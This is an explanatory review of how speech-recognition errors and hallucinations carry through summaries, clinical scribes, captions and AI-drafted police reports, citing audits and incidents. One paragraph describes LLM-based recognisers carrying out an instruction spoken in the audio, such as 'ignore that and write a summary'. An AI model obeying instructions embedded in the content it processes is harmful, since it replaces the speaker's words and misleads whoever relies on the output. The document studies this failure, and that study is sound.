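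*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) examined what information is lost when conversations are transcribed, translated and summarised. It used real telephone conversations in Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word summary of each conversation from each of three English versions: a human translation, a machine translation of the correct transcript, and a machine translation of a speech recogniser's transcript. The recogniser's WER ranged from 23% for Spanish to 50% for Arabic.

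Sung and colleagues checked each summary against the human translation. Between the best and worst inputs, the share of summary statements that the conversation supported fell by only two to four percentage points and stayed above 91%. The share of the conversation's important facts that made it into the summary fell much further, by 13% of its original value for Mandarin and 40% for Arabic. Recognition errors accounted for a quarter to a half of this drop, and translation for the rest. Given garbled text, GPT-4o tended to write summaries that were vaguer but still true.

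The summaries also distorted some facts. In one Spanish conversation, a man named Carlos received no help during a visit. The summary of the machine translation described him as "not receiving much attention", and when recognition errors were added, the summary described a "lack of interest shown by Carlos". A relative who had already bought a car was described as planning to buy it.

Such distortions may be more common than the high scores suggest, because the program that checked whether statements had support was lenient. In a separate test on full conversations, it rejected only 40% of the statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported, although some of those labels were doubtful. On the same summaries, faithfulness scores from a different automatic judge fell by 12 to 22 points. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) reports a similar disagreement for medical conversations. A language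 model judge rated summaries two to five points lower when they came from a recogniser's transcripts, while a measure of similarity in meaning showed no significant difference.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested five clinical scribe products on recordings of 14 simulated visits. Four of the products supplied transcripts, which contained an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the clinical note. Only 19.5% of these errors affected the note.

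Even so, 26.3% of the key facts across all five products' notes were missing or wrong, and about three quarters of these errors were omissions. Transcript quality was also a poor predictor of note quality. One product made about 21 transcript errors per visit and another about six, but they got 22% and 23% of the key facts wrong, respectively. Many medication errors seemed to start in the transcript, while much of the rest probably came from the note-writing stage. Anderson and colleagues did not run an oracle condition, so they could not determine exactly how much each stage contributed. The most dangerous error came from the product that supplied no transcript. The doctor in the recording ordered immediate admission and an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, but the note recorded admission as something to consider.

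Fluent, medically relevant errors are often passed on even when the average error is not. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) planted such errors at an earlier point, in the speech of a human interpreter. They scripted visits between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. One AI scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes, and another carried 12. So few cases give only a rough estimate of the rate, but the examples are informative because the scribes had access to the original Spanish as well as the interpretation.

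Sometimes a scribe used the original to repair the error. The interpreter left out that a child wheezed, but one of the two notes recorded it anyway. In other cases the note made an omission worse. A patient said in Spanish that he did not hear well, the interpreter dropped the remark, and one note stated that he had "no other hearing problems". In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools or bright-red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient answered no, and both notes recorded that he had neither, although he was never asked about black stools.

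### Using a language model to correct the transcript

Developers often add a language model between the recogniser and the next stage to correct the transcript. A model that sees only text can fix errors that look wrong, but many errors look plausible. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), just over a quarter of the substitutions examined changed the meaning but were still something the speaker could have said.

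Correction can work well when transcripts are poor. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the recogniser's five most likely transcripts of each sentence in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. On a public test set, the model fixed 1,751 errors, or 45% of the total, and introduced 422 new ones. The WER fell from 13.5% to 8.9%, lower than always choosing the best of the five transcripts would have achieved. To rule out memorisation, Hao and colleagues also recorded new sentences from unpublished texts. On these recordings, the WER fell from 21.1% to 13.8%, and the model improved 55% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse.

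When more of the transcripts are already correct, the model has fewer errors to fix and more chances to introduce new ones. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe three sets of recordings and then correct its own drafts without access to the audio. Gemini introduced at least one error into 32% of the correct drafts of synthetic Russian speech, 16% of those of Russian audiobooks and 13% of those of English medical dictation. Some of these changes affected only spelling, but others changed the meaning, as when "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". The overall WER on the audiobooks and the dictation improved by less than one point, so an evaluator who looked only at WER would not have noticed the new errors.

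Without the audio, Gemini reduced the number of errors in about a quarter of the faulty draft transcripts. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, a corrector that improves 25% of faulty transcripts and spoils 15% of correct ones would improve 25 and spoil 135. It would improve more than it spoils only if over 37.5% of the transcripts were faulty. A correction step that once helped can therefore start to do harm after an upgrade to the recogniser leaves fewer faulty transcripts.

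The new errors can also be more dangerous than the old ones. A recogniser transcribed oxiconazole, the name of an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", which is not a word. Gemini, working without the audio, changed it to "oxycontin", a brand of opioid painkiller. WER stays the same because the word is still wrong, but the error is harder for the next stage to detect. A pharmacist would query "oxyconosol", whereas "oxycontin" is a real drug name.

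Access to the audio prevented most of the damage. Gemini then introduced errors into only 1% to 3% of its own correct drafts, and it corrected another recogniser's "see you soon" to "seizure". But it also made fewer useful changes to its own drafts. For example, it left "forxa" in place, although it had corrected this to the drug name "forxiga" without the audio. Kudryavtsev and colleagues used different instructions in the two conditions, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited anything and showed no consistent benefit.

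A simpler safeguard is to give the corrector the recogniser's confidence scores. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a language model given these scores attempted far more corrections where confidence was low. On one set of recordings, it improved 64% of the low-confidence sentences and harmed 5%. On another, it improved 24% of the low-confidence sentences and harmed 12%, and it improved 10% of the high-confidence sentences and harmed 5%. The scores directed the model to the sentences that needed work, but in the second set it still harmed one low-confidence sentence for every two it improved.

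### Repairing one part at a time

The idea of replacing a stage's output with a better one predates today's language models, and an early study found that doing so can make the final output worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016; presented in 2017) examined a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned the list into 500 possible captions. A ranking model then chose the caption that best fitted the image.

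Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time, fed the corrected version back into the system and had workers rate the final captions. Without corrections, the system produced a satisfactory caption for 57.8% of the 1,000 images in the experiment.

| What people repaired | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
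| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking model | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairs to the ranking model helped most, although the designers had expected improvements to the detector to do so. Correcting the detector's list of activities made the captions slightly worse overall. The drop was seven images in 1,000 and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correct repair can make a caption worse. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model's new caption mentioned a person instead, because the model had learned that teddy bears seldom wear glasses. The new caption was less accurate than the original.

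A test of the detector alone would have recorded that repair as an improvement, because the detector's list was more accurate and the harm appeared only when the next component used it. The same thing can happen in speech systems. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 216 of the single-word edits turned a right command into a wrong one and 25 did the reverse, so correcting those 25 errors would have made the agent fail. Engineers may also have tuned a later stage to the old recogniser's usual errors, such as a particular misspelling of a drug name, and a more accurate recogniser would then break a correction that used to work.

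Oracle results have a related limit, because they measure the effect of one stage's errors while every other stage stays the same. Perfecting the captioning system's language model added only 1.5 percentage points, partly because most captions with bad language had other faults too. Nushi and colleagues advised the designers to improve the detector only together with the language model, because the existing language model limited the benefit of better word lists.

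## Audits of automatic transcripts and captions

The experiments above followed errors that testers had planted or provoked with noise. In an audit, researchers instead run a recogniser on recordings that people made for some other purpose and check the text against what the speakers said. This helps estimate how often errors occur in practice. It can also reveal errors no experimenter would have thought to plant, such as whole sentences that nobody spoke.

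### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside audit of OpenAI's Whisper. It used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to speak. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 of them from speakers with aphasia. They ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

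Whisper's hallucinations tended to change from run to run, while its text for real speech stayed much the same. The researchers used this difference to find hallucinations without reading every transcript. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash. A program selected segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the correct text, and human reviewers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. The method misses hallucinations that were identical in both transcripts, so the true figure was probably higher.

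Those 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text over the two runs. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful, in three categories that sometimes overlap.

| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Physical violence, sexual innuendo, stereotypes | After a sentence about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a line about a "blood-soaked stroller" |
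| False associations | 13% | Made-up names, relationships and health conditions | After a sentence about a girl who called her dad to fetch a cat from a tree, Whisper added "That's my daughter" |
| False authority | 8% | The language of video presenters, thanks to viewers, website links | After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" |

Many of the other hallucinations were loops of a few repeated words, which can be confusing but may leave the meaning intact. "That's my daughter" is a bigger problem for a later stage because it is short and grammatical and directly follows a correct sentence. Nothing in the transcript would lead a model compiling a family history to leave the daughter out.

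About 1.4% of segments contained hallucinations, and 38% of those were harmful, so harmful text appeared in about 0.5% of all segments. Because the segments were short, each run produced about four hallucinated transcripts per hour of audio, one or two of them harmful.

These rates don't apply to ordinary speech. More than half of the audio came from people with aphasia, and the other speakers were telling stories from pictures, which involves more hesitation than dictating a letter. The recogniser was also the spring 2023 version. "Harmful" describes only the content of the text, since nobody used these transcripts for anything. An invented "twice a day" in a prescription could hurt someone even though it fits none of the three categories, while a violent line in a research interview may hurt no one.

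Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from speakers without it. The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% against 1.1%, when they compared speakers similar in age, sex, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses contributed to the gap. Voice-detection software found little or no speech in 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for speakers without it.

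Pauses probably explain only part of the gap. Within each group, the segments with hallucinations were barely more silent than those without (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, 16.2% against 15.4% for the others). Koenecke and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for several characteristics at once. Its coefficients imply that going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words raise them by about 75%. The recogniser may have more chances to make an error in longer segments.

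Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another company's recogniser could have failed on different ones.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The drop is too large to be chance, since in the spring a segment that produced a hallucination in one run did so in the other about 80% of the time. They attribute the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. To check for new hallucinations, they also ran a random sample of 250 segments and found one. With a sample that small, the rate of new hallucinations could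 have been anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

### Why a recogniser writes text for noise

Whisper's encoder passes a numerical representation of the audio to a decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece. The decoder chooses each piece based on how likely it is given the audio and the text so far. When someone is speaking clearly, the audio determines most of these choices. During a pause, it determines very few, and the decoder may add text that often follows what it has already written, such as a recipe after a sentence about bread and butter.

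The training data made this worse. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking it by hand. Some stretches of silence, noise or music came with text, so Whisper learned to produce text for them. A video that shows the subtitle "Thank you for watching!" during its closing music would teach Whisper the mistake in the Cinderella example.

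Whisper tries to filter out invented text by discarding a segment if the estimated probability that nobody is speaking is high and the decoder's average confidence in its words is low. The decoder that wrote the text also produces both numbers. Aparin and colleagues found that invented text often comes with high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so it passes the filter.

The hallucinations may come from a fairly small part of the model. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off, one at a time, the decoder's 20 attention heads, which relate each piece of text to what came before. Three heads accounted for over 75% of the hallucinations on a set of street sounds. One available fix is to retrain only those three on noise paired with empty transcripts.

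Recordings without speech make hallucinations easy to count, because the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran more than 300,000 such clips through Whisper large-v3, and the model produced text for 40.3% of them. The same outputs recurred, including thanks, phrases from the ends of subtitle files, fillers, applause markers and spelled-out animal noises.

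Because the same phrases recur, Barański and colleagues collected the common ones in a "bag of hallucinations" and deleted them from finished transcripts. This simple filter can't remove a hallucination that isn't on the list, and it can delete real speech when a speaker actually says "thank you".

### Rates and fixes in 2025 and 2026

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) compared several fixes on three sets of non-speech clips. Without any fix, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 44% of clips of everyday sounds, 76% of clips of street sounds and 21% of clips from a broader collection. The small version of Whisper produced text for only 12% of the street-sound clips, although its WER on the harder of two sets of audiobook recordings was higher (8.4% against 5.9% for large-v3). Choosing between the two models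 by WER on these recordings would therefore select the one that produces far more false text from street sounds.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also measured how often each fix threw away real speech. The last two columns below show results on clearly read audiobooks.

| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips with invented text (average of three sets) | Real speech rejected | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
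| Unmodified | 47.2% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Stricter setting of the built-in filter | 46.0% | 0.08% | 4.2% |
| Phrase filter | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice detection before transcription | 5.2% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Projection, only when silence is suspected | 4.1% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 10.5% | 13.0% |

The phrase filter barely helped, but Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had to rebuild it from only 1,200 clips, and a longer list of phrases might catch more. Voice detection, which uses a separate program to cut out stretches without speech before the audio reaches Whisper, removed almost 90% of the hallucinations. Their own method, projection, identifies patterns in the decoder's internal states that distinguish clips with invented text from clips that Whisper correctly left blank, and removes those patterns while Whisper is running.

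Projection beats voice detection by about one percentage point on noise but loses some real speech, and that loss matters more when less of the audio is noise. In a set of 1,000 segments, 20 of them without speech, the milder form of projection would prevent about nine invented transcripts and delete about 28 segments of real speech. The two numbers would be equal if about 6% of segments had no speech. To avoid losing speech permanently, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and flagging them for review.

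Voice detection is the better choice on these figures, but read audiobooks are an easy test for it. A detector is most likely to cut people who speak faintly or with long hesitations, as many speakers in AphasiaBank do, and this comparison included no such speakers.

Measured hallucination rates also depend heavily on the counting rule. Aparin and colleagues report hallucinations for 86.9% of non-speech clips with Whisper large-v3 and 72.6% with the small version. They accepted text unless it failed both of the built-in filter's tests, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded it based on the no-speech probability alone. The two studies also used different clips, so a rate for Whisper on noise is hard to interpret without knowing the clips and filter settings. In Aparin and colleagues' tests, adjusting the encoder's internal states reduced the rates to 27.3% and 14.1%, with a small loss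 of accuracy on speech.

*Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that OpenAI's December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper's second version and about 70% fewer than OpenAI's previous GPT-4o transcription models. OpenAI ran the test itself, using background noise and speech with silent intervals. Salama gives no absolute rates. If Whisper's second version hallucinated text in 40% of such clips, for example, the new model would still do so in about 4%.

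#### Hallucinations in real speech

All these tests use clips of noise or silence, whereas a business call or consultation is mostly speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, looked for hallucinations in transcripts of companies' English-language earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries. They ran 57,390 segments through four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers. Paid annotators then listened to 3,611 of the segments on which the seven recognisers disagreed most. Two annotators labelled each segment independently, and a third settled disagreements.

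All seven recognisers hallucinated, in 21% to 44% of the labelled segments. Those percentages are high because the selection favoured difficult audio. Assuming that none of the other segments contained hallucinations gives a rough minimum rate for all 57,390 call segments of 1.3% to 2.8%, depending on the recogniser, and 1.5% for Whisper large-v3.

This minimum is close to the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found in 2023, but the definitions differ. HALAS counts a single stray "you" as a hallucination, while the earlier audit looked for longer additions. GPT-4o-mini rated more than a quarter of the HALAS hallucinations from large-v3 as severe, defined as changing or contradicting the meaning. The share was above 38% for Whisper large-v2 and two of the Nvidia models. The Nvidia results also show that hallucination is not limited to OpenAI's recognisers, though it may have been in 2023.

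On average, ten phrases made up 55% of each recogniser's hallucinations. Thirteen hallucinated phrases appeared in the output of all seven recognisers, including "okay", "thank you" and "question". People also say these phrases often on earnings calls, so filtering them out would be a poor fix.

Detecting the errors afterwards also works poorly. The best detector, which uses the recogniser's internal states, found 58.5% of the segments with hallucinations in large-v3's output, but 46% of the segments it flagged had none. Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues likewise warn in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* that WER often fails to show fabricated text.

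Newer recognisers built on large language models can also depart from the audio in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) sorts these into four kinds: translating the speech instead of transcribing it, carrying out an instruction in the speech or prompt, repeating a phrase in a loop, and dropping most of what the speaker said. The second kind would be a problem in a cascade because the next stage needs the speaker's words. If someone in a meeting says "ignore that and write a summary", a recogniser that carries out the instruction passes on something else.

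Speech LLMs can invent text for noise too. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which 11 models were asked what the speaker says in a clip without intelligible speech, and six made up a sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model gave one about rising tuition costs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one about a woman who asked about a movie. One smaller model answered "Thank you for watching!". The question wrongly implied that there was a speaker, which may have encouraged the models to supply words, and one clip can't show how often this happens.

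### Captions on children's videos

Captions usually go to a viewer rather than another system, and that viewer may be a small child. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) searched for words unsuitable for children in the automatic captions of 7,013 videos from 24 popular children's channels on YouTube, and in transcripts of the same videos from Amazon's transcription service.

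The typical error was one wrong word that sounded like the right one. "Crab" became "crap", and the caption for a line about being "strong and brave like Heracles" included the word "rape". On Ryan's World, a channel with over 30 million subscribers, "buy corn" became "buy porn", according to Slashdot's *YouTube's Captions Insert Explicit Language in Kids' Videos*, which quotes a WIRED report. The likely causes were background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and non-native speakers. Some videos without speech also received captions.

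Estimates of how common the problem was depend on the word list used. About 40% of the videos (2,768) had at least one word in their YouTube captions from a broad list of 1,301. Ramesh and colleagues built this list by merging a public list of offensive words with a list of taboo words that children use, then removing any that occurred five or more times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar family films. The 40% figure is not an error rate, because the list still contained words with innocent uses, such as "ho" in Santa Claus's "ho ho ho", and nobody counted how many of the matches were mistakes.

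Ramesh and colleagues narrowed the list to 16 words that are unmistakably inappropriate. Only 57 videos, or 0.8%, had one of these in their YouTube captions, and 31 of those came from a single cartoon channel. Amazon's transcripts had them in 813 videos, or 11.6%. These matches were errors, because two people listened to 100 randomly chosen passages with one of the five worst words and the word was never in the audio. The better-supported figure for YouTube's captions is therefore about 1% of videos.

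A later filter that looks for low confidence would have missed many of these words, because Amazon's service reported high confidence for them. Ramesh and colleagues also tried to repair single-word errors by blanking out the offensive word and having a language model choose a similar word that fitted the sentence. The best model restored the right word in 28% of the YouTube cases and 25% of the Amazon ones. In about one case in six, its first choice was itself a taboo word. BERT, a widely used model of the time, chose "porn" over "corn" to complete "I love". The models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but short sentences such as "you should also buy" still give little hint of the missing word.

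YouTube Kids, the version of the service for children, did not show automatic captions, which kept many of these errors from children without any improvement to the recogniser. Ramesh and colleagues found most English subtitles switched off there, while the same videos displayed them on ordinary YouTube. But many families used the ordinary site, where children could still see the errors. The policy also left deaf children who used the app without captions on any video that lacked human-made ones.

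Transcript errors can still cause harm when captions are hidden. Ramesh and colleagues note that earlier systems for detecting unsuitable videos had used automatic transcripts as evidence. If a transcript contains "bitch towel" where the presenter said "beach towel", a moderation system could flag a harmless video even though no child saw the caption.

### Scoring captions by seriousness

A list of 16 words catches only a few very bad errors. Broadcasters and regulators need a score that covers every error but counts a missing "not" for more than a missing comma. In one early attempt, a media-access centre at the Boston station WGBH asked caption users to rate the severity of different errors and used the ratings to weight the WER. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score came up in US regulatory discussions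 but won little support from consumers or the industry. A patent dispute then ended the automatic way of computing it, and the exact weights were lost.

The NER model has done better. Regulators in the UK and Canada have adopted it, and there are proposals to use it in the United States. Its inventors designed it for respeaking, in which a person repeats a programme's dialogue clearly into a speech recogniser, often shortening it along the way. *Comparison and Adaptation of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Quality Assessment of Re-Speaking* (2016) gives the formula:

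NER accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100%

N is the number of words in the captions, usually counting punctuation marks. E stands for edition errors, where the captioner's rewording loses or changes something, and R for recognition errors, where the software gets a word wrong. Trained evaluators rate each error and subtract 0.25 for a minor one, 0.5 for a normal one and 1 for a serious one. They subtract nothing for leaving out a word that the meaning doesn't need. Captions that score 98% or above count as good.

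NER counts a serious error only four times as much as a minor one. Captions of 200 words with ten minor errors lose 2.5 points out of 200 and score 98.75%. If the only error is a missing "no" that reverses what a doctor said about an allergy, the captions lose one point and score 99.5%. NER therefore still scores the captions with the reversed allergy statement higher, much as WER does. The 98% threshold also allows one serious error in every 50 words, or about three a minute at a normal speaking pace.

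Automatic captions have come close to that threshold or passed it, depending on the study. *Accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) tracked their progress using about 17,000 live captions from the UK, the US and Canada between 2018 and 2022. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) found average scores of 98.56% in English and 98.26% in Spanish. The captions often matched human quality but did worse on informal talk among several people.

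Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, got much lower scores from 70 clips of live American television. They compared the broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, with automatic captions from AppTek, which supplies them to broadcasters. They had 216 caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rate the captions from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Captions as broadcast | Automatic captions |
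|---|---|---|
| WER | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| NER accuracy | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Clips that reached 98% on NER | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Viewers' rating, captions in sync with the sound | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Viewers' rating, usual delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Correlation between WER and viewers' ratings | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| Correlation between NER and viewers' ratings | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The scoring rules explain part of the difference from earlier studies. Thompson and colleagues' evaluators followed American captioning guidelines and took off points for missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation and missing descriptions of sounds, which together made up many of the automatic captions' errors. The choice of channels may also matter. The broadcast captions lost the most points for large-scale omissions.

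The automatic captions scored twice as well as the broadcast ones on WER but slightly worse on NER. Viewers rated the two about the same when neither lagged behind the sound. NER requires hand-scoring by trained evaluators, which Alonso Bacigalupe (2024) calls complex and time-consuming, but it predicted the ratings no better than WER's simple count of word errors. Either score explained only about 15% of the clip-to-clip variation in ratings for automatic captions, compared with over 40% for broadcast captions.

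A score may still be accurate even when it differs from viewers' ratings, because viewers can mark down only the errors they notice. Viewers would probably spot "thirty million views on tick tock", but a deaf viewer may give a high rating to a fluent caption that has left out a "not". The study also asked viewers how much they had understood but didn't test them on the content. Its ratings are good evidence of what captions are like to use, but weaker evidence of whether viewers got the facts right.

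Caption errors that viewers notice can make them think less of the speaker. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues in which subtitle errors consistently lowered people's opinions of both the speaker and the content, although the speaker made no mistake.

Delay bothered viewers more than most errors did. The broadcast captions typically ran 7 to 12 seconds late, and viewers took off 1.4 points out of 7 for the delay. Hard-of-hearing viewers took off about two points. A two-second delay lowered the automatic captions' score by 0.4 points. One viewer found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, unless a large chunk was missing. This limits how much extra stages can help live captions, because a model or person correcting the text before it appears adds to the delay.

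## Incidents and field studies from systems in use

Reports on systems in use follow individual cases through to the people who read, sign or file the text, whereas an audit only counts the recogniser's mistakes. The reports often show who noticed an error and what it had turned into by then, but they can be vague about which stage caused it.

### An invitation that became an insult

In early 2025, Louise Littlejohn, a 66-year-old from Dunfermline in Scotland, received a voicemail from a Land Rover garage inviting her to an event. Apple's software transcribed the message on her iPhone. The transcript contained a question about whether she had "been able to have sex", followed by an insult. BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail* prints both the caller's words and the transcript.

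The caller said the event was "between the sixth and tenth of March", and the BBC suggests that "sixth" may have become "sex". The caller also told Littlejohn to "feel free to give me a call" if she was interested. In the transcript, "give me a call" follows "you piece of" and an obscenity, so the insult was probably a mistranscription of "feel free to".

Peter Bell, an Edinburgh University professor who specialises in speech technology, heard the recording and said it was challenging for a speech recogniser. He cited the phone line, the background noise and the caller's delivery, which sounded as if it were read from a script. The caller's Scottish accent may have contributed, but Bell considers the accent a solved problem when the audio is good.

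Bell was more surprised that a public product had no safeguard against such output. A filter that blanked out obscenities would have spared Littlejohn the shock, but it would not have restored the missing dates or offer of an appointment. It would also have removed the clearest sign that the transcript was wrong.

No other model processed the transcript, and Littlejohn caught the error herself. She first thought the call was a scam, then recognised the area code and remembered buying a car from the garage a few years earlier. Because the recording still existed, the BBC could confirm that the garage had left an ordinary business message. A company that kept only the text of the same call might have concluded that the garage's employee was abusive.

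### A disputed name in Chinese subtitles

A longer chain failed in February 2025 at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, which streamed its English-language international channel with live subtitles in other languages. According to Jiji Press's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), the system made English subtitles from the audio, and Google's AI then translated them.

On 10 February the channel reported China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States and mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. Some of the Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name, including one that read "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". An NHK employee noticed, and the broadcaster shut down the whole service that day (Japan News, *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report*, 2025). The service offered subtitles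 in nine languages according to Japan News, or ten according to Jiji Press.

The error probably arose at the translation stage. A recogniser that got "Senkaku" wrong would probably have produced a similar-sounding word, and "Diaoyu" sounds quite different. The translation system more likely produced the name that is usual in Chinese writing. Both names refer to the same islands, so the translation would be correct for many purposes, but it was an error here because it made a Japanese public broadcaster appear to endorse China's name for territory that the two countries dispute. Perfect English subtitles would not have prevented it, and neither WER nor a general translation score would give much weight to one place name.

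NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the problem of "unstable translations" had become apparent and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system. A new system could produce the same name unless NHK gave it a list of required names. NHK caught the error only because an employee was reading the Chinese subtitles. The service had run since 2020 and had added languages such as Ukrainian and Portuguese, but nobody has published a count of the mistakes viewers saw in any of its languages.

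### The police officer who became a frog

In the best-known incident, an AI-written police report from Utah stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Accounts agree that a film was playing near an officer's body camera and that the software included its story in the report, but they differ on nearly every other detail.

| | Park Record | FOX 13 News |
|---|---|---|
| Who told the story | Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, who heard it from his son-in-law | Sergeant Rick Keel of the Heber City police |
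| Police department | West Jordan | Heber City |
| Film | "Harry Potter" | "The Princess and the Frog" |
| Software | Not named | Code Four, by implication |

Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that Sever told the city council the story in late October 2025. Heber City didn't begin its trial of such software until early November, so Sever could not have been describing a report from that trial. But FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* places the incident in Heber City during the trial. Two departments may each have had a frog report, or the story may have changed as officers repeated it. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* spread FOX 13's account more widely but relied on FOX 13 for it, so it isn't separate confirmation.

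The recogniser may have transcribed the film's dialogue correctly, in which case the error arose when the language model treated the dialogue as a description of events at the scene. A stage that separated the television's sound from the speech of people in the room could have prevented this. A report-writing model with access to the video could also have prevented it, if it recognised the screen. Code Four uses both sound and video, while Draft One, a rival product from the police equipment company Axon, uses only sound. No outlet has published the transcript, so this explanation is a guess.

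Sever said that the report read as if an officer had written it, up to the line "And then the officer turned into a frog, and a magic book appeared". Anyone who reads that line will notice the mistake. If a character in a television crime drama says "I've got a gun", the software could write a believable sentence about a threat. That mistake would be more dangerous, because only someone who remembered the scene or watched the footage could tell that the sentence was false.

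Software can also misinterpret words that were transcribed correctly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a US digital rights group, asks what Draft One does when a person says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening. If the software treats one "yeah" as an answer, the report could contain an admission that nobody made. EFF gives no example of this happening.

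The frog story is also no basis for estimating how often such errors occur. That would require checking a known number of reports against the recordings. EFF learned that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, produced more than 3,000 reports with Draft One between December 2024 and March 2025, and one famous mistake from another state is no guide to how many of those were wrong. News outlets also favour funny or offensive errors, which reviewers are most likely to catch. A plausible error that passed review and harmed someone would be much less likely to make the news.

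### Planted errors and the cost of careful reading

Police departments rely on officers to correct the drafts. Draft One inserts prompts for details such as a suspect's appearance, and the officer must fill in or delete each one before continuing. EFF notes that officers can delete the prompts quickly without adding anything. The officer then signs a statement that the report matches what they remember, unless the department has turned that statement off. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had at least three times let officers get around the safeguards against unread reports.

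Departments can turn on a stricter check in Draft One that puts obvious errors into every draft. The officer has to find and correct them before moving on. Sergeant Skyler Talbot of the Summit County Sheriff's Office in Utah told the Park Record that this "really forced" deputies to read their reports.

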